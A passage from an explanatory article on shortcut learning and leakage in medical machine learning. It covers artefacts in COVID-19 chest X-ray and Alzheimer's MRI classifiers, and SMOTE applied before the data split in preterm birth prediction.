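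They also trained a pair of networks to translate negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back. Each translator is trained against another network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones. Translating a picture there and back must also restore the original, which discourages needless changes. The translators altered the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the image borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the translated pictures to the new class. These pictures work as counterfactual explanations, but they can't show which change mattered because many things change at once.

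Editing one part of an image at a time gives firmer evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. The positive image's log odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of COVID-19 and the probability of its absence) fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a confident positive prediction. They compared both changes with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive image's output as much, and only four raised the negative image's output more.

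In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in positive images. This raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120, which was not enough to change the diagnosis.

### Contrast and sharpness

A heatmap can point to markers and shoulders because they occupy specific parts of the image. Contrast and sharpness, which also vary with the X-ray machine and the processing software, affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for these two properties that doesn't need a heatmap.

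The researchers took 46,894 X-rays without findings from a hospital in Boston, split them randomly in half, and changed the sharpness of one half. They then trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since the images showed no disease, the network could only learn to recognise sharpness. They trained another network on contrast in the same way and called the two networks "detectives".

Before using a detective, the researchers checked it on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in Detroit. The positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and the same months, so a detective should be unable to separate them. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56 for five network designs. When they altered the sharpness or contrast of one class, the detectives separated the classes perfectly.

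Zhang and colleagues then applied the detectives to COVIDx, a widely used public dataset of 29,986 training images. The sharpness detective separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detective with 0.81, though neither had learned anything about COVID-19. On three datasets that medical institutions had put together, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. These three are nearly free of the two shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues describe them as free, but some of the AUCs differ from 0.5 by more than chance. In one of the three, a BIMCV collection, both the positive and negative images came from the region's hospitals during the pandemic.

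A detective shows only that a cue is available, so Zhang and colleagues also trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and one on the Henry Ford data, and compared their AUCs:

| Training data | Held-back images, same dataset | University of Wisconsin | BIMCV | MIDRC (many US institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The classifier with the perfect internal score did much worse than the other one everywhere else. COVIDx may well contain other artefacts, such as markers, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of contrast and sharpness. It does support DeGrave and Janizek's advice in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that every institution in a study should contribute both positive and negative images. Janizek added that better data made a sizable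 difference in their experiments, while the choice of network made little difference.

Heatmaps are poor at revealing such cues because they can only distribute a score over locations. Suppose higher contrast adds 5 to a network's output and the effect is spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel then receives about 0.0001, so no region stands out.

Sharpness can be more misleading. For example, a row of six pixels across the edge of a rib might have brightness 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4. A network that measures sharpness by adding up the squared differences between neighbours would compute 16. In a blurrier picture, the row might be 0, 0, 1, 3, 4, 4, which gives 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. In both pictures the scores lie around the edge of the rib, because brightness changes only there. A radiologist might be reassured by a heatmap that highlights structures in the chest, although the network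 measures only how sharp the picture is. The adapted LRP of Kauffmann and colleagues separates levels of detail, which an ordinary heatmap does not do.

Cropping the X-ray to the lungs does not remove these cues either. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier classifier that was trained on lung tissue alone and got nearly perfect results, but did not repeat them on hospital data.

### Hiding the lungs

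A masking test hides the medically relevant part of an image and measures how well the classifier still performs. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 93,203 images from PadChest, where the task was to recognise five other chest conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs). It also applied the test to Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, where the task was to detect glaucoma and the relevant region is the optic disc.

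They trained DenseNet-121 on five versions of each dataset: the whole image, the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline, the image with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, only the lungs, and only the rectangle. The rectangle matters because blacking out the lungs along their outline still reveals their shape, and because the rectangle also covers the heart, which lies between the lungs.

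With the rectangle hidden during both training and testing, the networks still reached an AUC on PadChest of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the beam reached 0.72 and 0.60. The networks must therefore have used further information from outside the lungs.

A radiology resident could hardly use that information. The test images with hidden lungs included 35 cases of the five conditions. He found two, one of them an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. The sample is small and he was the only reader, but the result makes it less likely that the networks were using ordinary medical signs at the edge of the mask.

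Training a new network on masked images shows that the unmasked part carries information about the class, but not that a network trained on whole images uses that information. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested their networks trained on whole images on masked ones. For all five conditions, these networks did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible, and some of the lungs-only results were close to chance. This is strong evidence that the networks relied on the surroundings, but not that they ignored the lungs, because lungs cut out on a black background look unlike anything in their training data.

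The next table gives AUCs for glaucoma on Chákṣu, with the same masking in training and test images. It also gives AUCs for two chest conditions, from networks trained on PadChest and tested on whole images from ChestX-ray14.

| Visible during training | Glaucoma, Chákṣu | Effusion, ChestX-ray14 | Pneumonia, ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Only the region | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
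| Only the rectangle | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| All but the region | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| All but the rectangle | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The features that the networks learned from outside the lungs were of little use on X-rays from another hospital, as one would expect of artefacts. But networks trained only on the lungs also did badly on those X-rays, so hiding the surroundings during training did not solve the problem.

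Masking can't expose a shortcut that is hidden along with the optic disc, so the glaucoma results can look sound because performance nearly disappears without the disc. Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma pictures only. For the network trained on discs alone, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1. The network evidently treated a large disc as a sign of glaucoma, whereas doctors look at the size of the cup inside the disc relative to the disc.

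The researchers compared these results with SHAP maps, which they made by covering patches of the image. For enlarged hearts, SHAP highlighted the heart and also pacemakers, which often accompany the condition but do not cause it. Masking alone would not have identified the pacemaker. On X-rays with hidden lungs, SHAP highlighted areas near the edge of the image where the researchers saw nothing relevant. On the eye photographs, it highlighted the optic disc, which is not reassuring given the effect of disc size.

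Sourget and colleagues note that SHAP may miss cues such as the noise of a particular scanner. Masking has an advantage here because noise that covers the whole image remains in any part left visible. A high AUC with the lungs hidden would show that some cue exists, but not which one. If the cue is a visible object, a heatmap can suggest what to edit, as it did with the laterality markers.

### Data from many hospitals and the work of 2026

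Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, trained ten published network designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospital centres, 8,337 of them positive. AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 on held-back images from the same database. They ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 on images from Leeds, whose hospitals had not contributed training data, and from 0.59 to 0.71 on images from Granada, Spain. The best results are close to those of the Henry Ford classifier. They suggest that classifiers can reach an AUC of somewhat under 0.8 on this task from a chest X-ray, and that much of the 0.99 in the early studies came from artefacts.

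The networks evidently responded to real lung disease, though not only to COVID-19. Harkness and colleagues knew whether some of the Leeds patients had another kind of pneumonia. When those who did were excluded, the best network's AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.78 on all Leeds patients. This comparison is rough because the groups of patients also differ in other ways. The same network trained on images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs had an AUC of 0.77 in Leeds, so it could do well without markers or image borders.

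Other results may still reflect artefacts. The researchers labelled all X-rays from before 2019 as negative, which is medically correct, but any difference between older and newer images then partly predicts the class. Cropping would not remove such a difference. It also did not remove a gap between the sexes, as one of the networks using cropped images found 75% of the positive cases among men and 62% of those among women. The fall in performance in Granada is hard to interpret because the hospital there used a different definition of a positive case and its images came from one type of scanner.

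*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to stop classifiers from relying on the surroundings of the evidence. It uses the term "framing sensitivity" for a prediction's tendency to change with those surroundings. The method trains a second network to distinguish the classifier's heatmaps from outlines of the lungs, and rewards the classifier when the second network classifies its heatmaps as lung outlines. With DenseNet-121, the share of the heatmap outside the lungs fell from 32.5% to 27.0%, and the F1 score rose from 0.898 to 0.926.

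These numbers measure where the heatmap lies, which is what the training rewarded. The researchers did not report how predictions change when the area around the lungs changes. A heatmap that training has pushed towards the lungs is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than one that falls there without such training. A network can also still use sharpness or contrast inside the lungs. Leakage may also have raised the test scores, because the researchers added altered copies of images from the smaller classes before they split the data.

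*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, focuses on the lung area. During training, the researchers blur it to weaken texture, shuffle 16 tiles of it to disturb shape, and halve its brightness. They penalise the network if one of these changes affects the output much more than the others. This addresses image-wide cues more directly than a heatmap can. The F1 score of DenseNet-121 rose from 0.899 to 0.931. It is not clear, however, that a good classifier should depend equally on texture, shape and brightness.

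The two papers also report heatmap percentages that are hard to reconcile. The June paper reports that 67.5% of the heatmap falls inside the lungs, while the August paper reports 90.4%, although both appear to describe the same untreated DenseNet-121 and give identical error tables for it. Both studies used a single public collection that combines images from several sources, and neither tested its classifiers on X-rays from another hospital.

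## Brain scans with the skull removed in Alzheimer's classification

Taking every scan from one study avoids many differences between sources, but researchers can still introduce an artefact when they prepare the scans, as may happen with brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. The disease destroys tissue, so the brain shrinks, especially in the hippocampus (which memory depends on) and the cortex (the brain's outer layer), and its fluid-filled ventricles grow. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows these changes in a three-dimensional picture made of small cubes called voxels.

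Skull-stripping is a preprocessing step that removes the scalp, the skull and the membranes around the brain from an MRI scan of the head. A program classifies certain voxels as brain, together called the brain mask, and turns all the others black. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (2025) recommends the step because it reduces non-biological differences between datasets and directs a model towards the brain. In the review's own example image, a little tissue near the edge of the cortex was also removed. According to *GOUHFI* (2025), most neuroimaging studies strip the skull, but the quality of the result depends heavily on the scanner, its settings and the image quality.

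Stripping also leaves a sharp edge between the brain and a black background. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues tested whether networks learn this edge instead of changes in the tissue. Some of the same researchers had found the opposite problem in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022). Heatmaps in that study showed that features outside the brain were crucial to an Alzheimer's classifier, which would be a reason to strip the skull.

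### Eight versions of the same scans

The scans came from the widely used Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) dataset. The researchers chose 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 people with normal cognition, matching the two sets on age and sex. Without matching, a network might predict the disease from signs of age. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) examines such demographic shortcuts in Alzheimer's classifiers. Each person contributed five or six scans on average, so the researchers kept all of a person's scans in the same part of the split to prevent leakage.

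The researchers stretched every scan to fit a standard template brain and made a copy of each with the skull removed. They then converted both versions to black and white at three thresholds, 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter, the brain's inner tissue. Voxels above the threshold became white and the rest black. At the lowest threshold, a scan without the skull is close to a filled silhouette of the brain. As the threshold rises, the ventricles turn black, and then the shape of the hippocampi becomes clearer.

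This design is a preprocessing ablation, in which researchers change a preparation step, retrain the same network and compare the results. They trained the network 30 times on each of the eight versions of the data, using ten random splits and three sets of starting weights per split, and left out runs that failed to converge. The network was small, with 0.3 million parameters, because a standard network with 42 million would have been prone to memorising the training scans.

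The table gives each version's average accuracy on the test scans and the correlation of its heatmaps with those of the reference version, the stripped grey-scale scans.

| Brightness values | Accuracy, whole | Accuracy, stripped | Heatmap correlation, whole | Heatmap correlation, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-scale | 71.1% | 81.6% | 0.13 | 1 (reference) |
| Black and white, 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% | 0.08 | 0.58 |
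| Black and white, 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The network hardly needs grey values to classify the skull-stripped scans. Accuracy is still 81.6% when grey values are removed at the highest threshold, and 78.1% when the scans are reduced to near-silhouettes. The outline of the brain therefore carries a good deal of information about the class. As with the X-rays without lungs, this does not prove that a network trained on the unaltered scans relies on the same information.

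Removing the skull from the grey-scale scans raises accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, but it both removes tissue that could interfere with classification and creates the edge. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* also reports a gain, from 78.2% to 82.0%, and attributes it to the removal of noise and irrelevant features, though the accuracies in both cases are also consistent with an effect of the edge.

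The whole scans complicate both, because reducing them to black and white at the highest threshold raises accuracy from 71.1% to 78.0% without a brain mask. That is about two thirds of the gain from skull stripping. Thresholding only discards information, so the networks trained on grey-scale whole scans must have failed to use some of the information in them. Sharp contrasts are probably easier for a small network to learn. Tinauer and colleagues had also tuned the network's design on stripped grey-scale scans, which may have put the whole scans at a disadvantage.

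### Whether accuracy stayed stable

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy, sensitivity (the share of patients' scans classified correctly) and specificity (the same share for healthy people) "remained stable across preprocessing conditions". That fairly describes the four skull-stripped versions, whose results lie within four percentage points of each other, but not the full set of eight, whose accuracies range from 62.5% to 81.6%.

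The claim rests on exact McNemar tests, which compare two networks on the same test scans and count only the scans that exactly one of them classifies correctly. Each test set has about 297 scans. Suppose only the network for stripped scans is right on 60 of them and only the other network is right on 30, a gap in accuracy of about ten percentage points. If the two networks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 450 comparisons.

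The researchers ran 600 such tests, each comparing the reference with one other version on one measure in one run, and corrected for the number of tests. The ordinary form of this correction requires the strongest of 600 results to have a p-value below about 1 in 12,000. They used a more lenient variant, but a real gap of ten points could still often fail to reach significance in a single run.

After the correction, 120 of the 600 differences were significant. Of these, 100 involved three versions, the whole scans in grey-scale and at the two lower thresholds. The other 20 involved the black-and-white stripped scans or the whole scans at the highest threshold. If the tests were spread evenly over the seven versions, about 39% were significant for the first three and about 6% for the other four. This is fairly strong evidence of a real difference between whole and stripped scans, but the tests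 treat scans of the same person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

### What the heatmaps add

The researchers drew LRP heatmaps for all eight versions. For the reference version, relevance lay mainly along the brain's boundary. The near-silhouettes produced the most similar heatmaps, with a correlation of 0.58, while no whole-scan version exceeded 0.23. At thresholds of 27.5% and above, the networks also used the ventricles, and at 41.25% they used the hippocampi. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mostly on the brain's volume and shape, especially on contours that skull-stripping introduces.

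A correlation of 0.58 does not rule out other cues. The researchers also compared the regions that hold the top 10% of relevance, dividing the number of voxels two regions share by the number that lie in at least one of them. The highest overlap with the reference was 0.17, which for two regions of equal size means that they share only 29% of their voxels. The results also depend on the measure. On a structural similarity index, whole scans at the lowest threshold score 0.87, slightly above the 0.86 of stripped scans at the middle threshold, although their correlation with the reference is only 0.08. Their index is probably high because both heatmaps are almost empty over large areas.

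Part of the similarity between the stripped versions comes from the method, because LRP assigns no relevance to black voxels. All relevance in a stripped scan must therefore fall inside the brain mask, whereas in a whole scan it can also fall on the skull or scalp. The comparison also lacks a useful baseline. The reference heatmaps match themselves perfectly, but heatmaps from two networks trained on the same stripped scans with different starting weights would not. If those heatmaps typically correlated at 0.6, 0.58 would be about as high as one could expect, but if they correlated at 0.95, 0.58 would point to a substantial difference.

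*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review, describes three earlier heatmap studies of Alzheimer's classifiers, all of which identified the hippocampi and other parts of the temporal lobe as important. At least one summarised relevance by brain region, a method that could miss the brain's outline because the outline runs along many regions. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, set out to judge heatmaps by their overlap with a map of affected regions from a large meta-analysis. High overlap would suggest that the evidence is in the right place, but near the cortex it could not show whether the classifier relied on thinning tissue or the edge of a mask.

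### Outlines from another hospital

The accuracies in the table all come from ADNI. Tinauer and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, although they also tested their networks on scans from local studies in Graz, Austria. Patterns that a network learns from outlines may not carry over to another hospital, because the scanner and its settings affect how much tissue the stripping program leaves at the edge of the brain. Suppose the masks average 1,000 cubic centimetres for patients and 1,050 for healthy people, and a network diagnoses Alzheimer's below 1,025. If every mask in a new hospital is 40 cubic centimetres larger, the averages become 1,040 and 1,090. Patients' masks are still 50 cubic centimetres smaller on average, but the network classifies most patients as healthy because its cut-off is now too low.

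Comparing AUC with accuracy could reveal such a shift if the AUC used the networks' probabilities, because accuracy would fall while the ranking stayed the same. The paper's AUCs for ADNI equal the average of sensitivity and specificity in all eight versions, as they would if the researchers had calculated them from the final yes-or-no answers. They therefore add almost no information beyond the accuracies.

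### Real shrinkage or errors in the mask

The outline of the brain could be an artefact, a signal or both. Doctors already use brain volume as a marker of Alzheimer's disease, and Tinauer and colleagues call volumetry "well-established" in the same sentence that describes it as artificially introduced. The mask comes from the scan, so stripping can't add any information about the patient that the scan didn't contain. If patients' outlines differ because their brains have shrunk, the network is using a real sign of the disease, though a coarse one, since normal ageing and other illnesses also shrink the brain. Such a network might still help confirm a diagnosis, but it would be much less useful for finding the disease before the brain has visibly shrunk, which the researchers hope MRI will make possible.

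The mask also contains errors, which would be an artefact if they differed between patients and healthy people. That could happen if, for example, wider gaps of fluid around a shrunken brain made its edge easier or harder to find. *Knowledge-Guided Robust MRI Brain Extraction for Diverse Large-Scale Neuroimaging Studies* tested its own skull-stripping method on ADNI and found no significant difference in quality between diagnostic groups. Tinauer and colleagues used another program, so this result is only weak evidence that the errors in their masks did not differ between groups.

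*An unexpected confounder* (Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika, 2024) provides the closest independent evidence. It found that networks use brain shape to classify scans from different databases even where shape has no clinical relevance. The effect disappeared when Dauchelle and colleagues added deformable registration, which bends each brain until its contour matches the others. Tinauer and colleagues also used a registration method that bends the scans, yet their near-silhouettes still gave 78.1%, possibly because Dauchelle and colleagues specifically aligned the contours. Tinauer and colleagues note that their registration does not fully correct for shrinkage, which varies from region to region.

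An experiment that changes only the masks could distinguish between the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for networks retrained on skull-stripped grey-scale scans.

| Mask | Errors in the mask explain the gain | Real shrinkage of the outline explains it | Removing the skull explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each brain's automatic mask | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high |
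| Each brain's outline, corrected by hand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high |
| One mask for all brains | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays high |

Whoever corrects the brain outlines must not know the diagnoses. The shared mask has to fit inside every brain, because a dark gap of fluid at its edge would reveal the brain's true surface. This would cut away some cortex, so the researchers would need to measure how much that loss alone lowers accuracy, which they could do by shrinking each brain's own mask by a similar amount. Accuracy might well fall somewhat with the shrunken masks and further with the shared one.

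Researchers could also test the existing networks without retraining them, by changing the brain's outline in a test scan and leaving the inside alone, much as others edited the copyright tag out of a horse photograph. Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, use counterfactual images to measure how much a disease classifier relies on a shortcut. They study attributes such as sex, race and scanning site, but the approach would also suit brain outlines.

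### Other tests of preprocessing

A preprocessing ablation is more informative when it compares both scores and heatmaps. Whole scans at the highest threshold and stripped grey-scale scans differ by less than four points in accuracy, but the correlation of 0.23 between their heatmaps suggests that the networks reach similar results in different ways. Tinauer (2025), in *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, found the same pattern with R2* maps, which measure how quickly the MRI signal decays in each voxel. Clustering the heatmaps showed that preprocessing and training choices changed what the networks relied on even when their scores were similar. The skull-stripping paper suggests quantitative maps like these as a more robust alternative to ordinary scans, but preprocessing evidently still matters when they are used.

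In *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger ablation that measured only scores. They pretrained networks without labels on 20,000 brain scans at several levels of preprocessing, then trained small classifiers on the resulting representations. For cognitive impairment, the best AUC was 0.68 with basic preprocessing and 0.75 when they also stripped the skull, evened out the brightness and aligned the brains. With only 235 scans for this task, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.04 to 0.21, so there may be no gain. Because they added the three steps together, any gain can't be attributed to skull stripping alone.

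They then tested each network on the other kind of scan. The network pretrained on basic scans reached 0.73 on heavily processed ones, but the network pretrained on heavily processed scans reached only 0.64 on basic ones. This test is a useful addition to an ablation because it shows how a network performs when a hospital prepares its scans differently.

Skull-stripping remains common in work on Alzheimer's disease. *AD-CARE* (2026), which presents a diagnostic system built around a language model, removes the skull from every scan, as does *DBHiCo* (2026), a training method for classifying MRI scans. *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026) raises the possibility that classifiers rely on preprocessing artefacts and starts from raw scans instead. It also gives its network maps of the probability that each voxel is grey matter, white matter or fluid.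 Like skull-stripped scans, these maps are produced by software and trace the outline of the brain.

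## Preterm birth prediction with synthetic examples added before testing

Skull-stripping treats each scan separately, so doing it before splitting the data causes no leakage. SMOTE makes each artificial example of the smaller class from two real ones, so using it before the split lets information from the test data into training. Studies of preterm birth prediction show how large the effect can be.

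A birth is preterm if it happens before 37 weeks of pregnancy. Doctors find it hard to tell whether a woman with symptoms of early labour will deliver early. The electrohysterogram, which records the electrical activity of the uterus through electrodes on the abdomen, may help. The Term/Preterm Electrohysterogram Database, public since 2008, contains 300 recordings of about 30 minutes, each from a different pregnancy. Of these pregnancies, 262 ended at term and 38 preterm, an imbalance ratio of 6.9.

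Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine-learning studies that used the database, many of which reported near-perfect results. Vandewiele and colleagues considered only three sound, and those three had modest results. One reached 89% accuracy on recordings for which always answering "term" would give 86%, and another raised AUC from 0.57 to 0.60 with a new feature. Eight studies had tested on a selected subset of the recordings. Two had cut the recordings into segments, which causes leakage if segments of one recording end up in both the training and test sets. The other eleven appeared to have oversampled the data (added examples of the smaller class) before splitting it.

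### How SMOTE makes a new example

Nitesh Chawla and colleagues published SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, in 2002. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted more than 34,000 works that cite it, half of them outside computer science. To make an artificial preterm recording, the program takes a real one, finds the five preterm recordings most similar to it, picks one of the five at random, and places a new point on the line between the two:

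$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+\lambda\,(x_j-x_i),\qquad \lambda\sim U(0,1)$$

Here x_i and x_j are the feature values of the two real recordings, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose two features describe each recording, a typical frequency in hertz and a measure of irregularity. If the two recordings have the values (0.40, 0.90) and (0.50, 0.70) and λ is 0.25, the new point is (0.425, 0.85). The program labels it "preterm", although it doesn't come from a real pregnancy. The label is reasonable if preterm recordings form a compact region, and less reasonable if term recordings lie between the two preterm ones.

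To balance the classes, SMOTE has to make 262 − 38 = 224 artificial recordings. About 85% of the preterm class is then artificial.

### How test recordings reach the training data

Vandewiele and colleagues tested with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing once.

Suppose the researcher adds the 224 artificial recordings before splitting the data into training and test parts. Each artificial recording is made from two of the 38 real preterm recordings, so each real one is used in about twelve artificial ones on average (448/38). When a real preterm recording lands in the test part, about ten or eleven of those twelve are in the training part. All are labeled "preterm", and many have feature values close to those of the test recording. No artificial recordings are made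 from term recordings. A classifier can therefore do well by memorizing the training points and labeling anything close to an artificial one "preterm", even if it has learned nothing about preterm birth.

The test set also contains artificial recordings. For 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9), both parents are in the training set, so the test partly measures whether the classifier can recognise a point between two it has already seen.

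The same arithmetic gives the share of artificial training points that have at least one parent in the test part. It is 1 − 0.9² = 19% with ten folds, and 1 − 0.8² = 36% with a single split that sets aside a fifth of the data. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, measured 36.6% with such a single split, using the records of 7,043 telephone customers to predict who will cancel. The share is zero if the researcher splits the data first and runs SMOTE only on the training part.

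### Random data and eleven published methods

Vandewiele and colleagues first showed the effect on data with no pattern to learn. They generated 10,000 points with five random numbers each and labelled a random 10% of them positive. A classifier reached an AUC of 0.49 without SMOTE and 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after the split, about the same as guessing. When they applied SMOTE before the split, the AUC was 0.95.

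They then rebuilt the methods of the eleven suspect studies, which meant programming more than fifty features. Where a description left out a detail, they chose the option that favoured the method. The table shows the six methods for which the original studies reported an AUC for all recordings. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that makes more artificial points from some examples than from others.

| Classifier and oversampling method | AUC reported | Rebuilt, oversampled before the split | Rebuilt, oversampled after the split | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
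|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 99.4% | 99.3% | 62.4% | 57.5% |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 99.0% | 99.1% | 54.3% | 50.8% |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 98.6% | 96.1% | 57.4% | 46.4% |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 94.0% | 96.4% | 47.0% | 43.8% |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 94.0% | 95.6% | 50.7% | 49.1% |
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 92.0% | 96.6% | 60.8% | 49.5% |

Vandewiele and colleagues could come near the reported scores only by oversampling before the split. When they oversampled after the split, no AUC exceeded 65.3%, even though they tried 19 methods and tuned each one. Because they worked from published descriptions, the match between the second and third columns doesn't strictly prove that each team made this error.

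It is unclear how much real information about preterm birth remains. With 38 preterm and 262 term recordings, the AUC of a useless score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about five points. The best of eleven methods could reach 62.4% with only a weak signal, and several of the others are indistinguishable from guessing. A single feature had an AUC of 69%, higher than any complete method, but it was the best of several thousand features on the same recordings, so luck probably contributed.

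Intharah and colleagues write that Vandewiele and colleagues found "more than 20 studies" whose scores fell sharply once the data were split before synthetic examples were added. In their 2020 preprint, Vandewiele and colleagues reviewed 24 machine-learning studies but reproduced eleven, so the larger number may come from the review.

### How common the error is

A reviewer of the preterm study called the error obvious, and Vandewiele and colleagues replied that it had passed peer review many times. The error is still common. Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample from 14,738 papers that apply resampling to a practical problem, and obtained the full text of 110. In 46 of these, the researchers had resampled the whole dataset before splitting it, in 41 they stated that they had resampled only the training data, and in 23 they did not specify which. After weighting by period, Intharah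 and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications contain the error, with a 95% interval from 26% to 48%. They found no trend over time. AI agents coded the papers, and the team checked a sample of the coding and found no mistakes. The main uncertainty is that they could not obtain 34 of the sampled papers.

The effect of leakage varies a good deal from case to case. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2024) compared oversampling before and after splitting the data, using 15 datasets of measurements from medical images. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) studied a simpler form of leakage by copying 20% of the test examples, with their labels, into the training data. Across eight datasets, this raised AUC by only 1.5 points on average, with increases of 2.6 points for random forests and 0.7 points for logistic regression.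 A random forest combines many decision trees and can isolate a single example, while logistic regression fits one smooth boundary. The average is low partly because a simple model already had an AUC near 1 on several of the datasets, leaving little room for inflation.

In Roy's customer data, SMOTE before the split raised the average F1 score of ten classifiers from 0.58 to 0.84. Class weights, which make errors on the smaller class count more during training and create no new examples, left F1 at 0.57 whether Roy used the correct order of steps or the faulty one. He rightly attributes the increase to the artificial points, but not all of it comes from memorised test data, because SMOTE before the split also balances the test data, and F1 depends on the class sizes. A model that catches 80% of the customers who cancel and wrongly flags 27% of the others has an F1 of 0.63 when 26.5% of customers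 cancel, as in the original data, and 0.77 when half do. Roy measured 0.63 and 0.78 for logistic regression, so the balanced test set could explain nearly all of that model's increase. AUC does not depend on class sizes, so the 0.95 on random data is clearer evidence of leakage.

### Ranking and thresholds after a correct split

SMOTE can still help researchers who split their data before applying it, though often only by shifting the classifier's cutoff between the classes. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets and six learning algorithms, which gave 636 comparisons. SMOTE gave the better G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity, in 83.5% of them. It gave the better AUC, which measures only ranking, in 49.7%, and the better area under the precision-recall curve in 34.3%.

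A lower threshold can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a classifier detects 40% of preterm births and correctly classifies 95% of term births, so its G-mean is √(0.40 × 0.95) = 0.62. With a lower threshold, the same classifier might detect 65% of preterm births and correctly classify 75% of term births, for a G-mean of 0.70, while still ranking the recordings in the same order. In the benchmark, choosing the threshold on the training data gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did, for both random forests and gradient boosting (another method that combines decision trees).

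Some benchmarks favour oversampling, and changing the decision threshold can't explain all of their results. The largest is by György Kovács, one of Vandewiele's co-authors, who ran 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets. Intharah and colleagues report that SMOTE improved ranking in this benchmark, raising the average AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 with support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 with single decision trees. Kovács did not test strong tree ensembles, class weights or tuned thresholds, and several later studies found that the gains largely disappear with stronger algorithms. But when Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, used random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets, the average AUC still rose from 0.850 to 0.867. In the preterm data, oversampling after the split raised the AUC of every rebuilt method by 2 to 11 points, though the small number of preterm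 recordings makes these gains uncertain. Since SMOTE sometimes improves ranking, it seems fair to treat it as an option and compare it each time with the same model trained on the original data.

SMOTE may help the newest models for tabular data least. A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets and predicts the classes in a new table directly from its labelled rows. Intharah and colleagues tested one such model, TabPFN-3.5, with default settings on 38 tasks. SMOTE lowered its median AUC by 0.017 and its area under the precision-recall curve by 0.032, and made its probabilities worse. Without SMOTE, TabPFN-3.5 ranked examples better than random forests and gradient boosting did, whether or not those models used SMOTE.

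### What rebalancing does to predicted risks

The effect of rebalancing on probabilities follows from Bayes' rule. If π is the share of positives in the training data, the odds that an example with features x is positive are

$$\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid 1)}{p(x\mid 0)}$$

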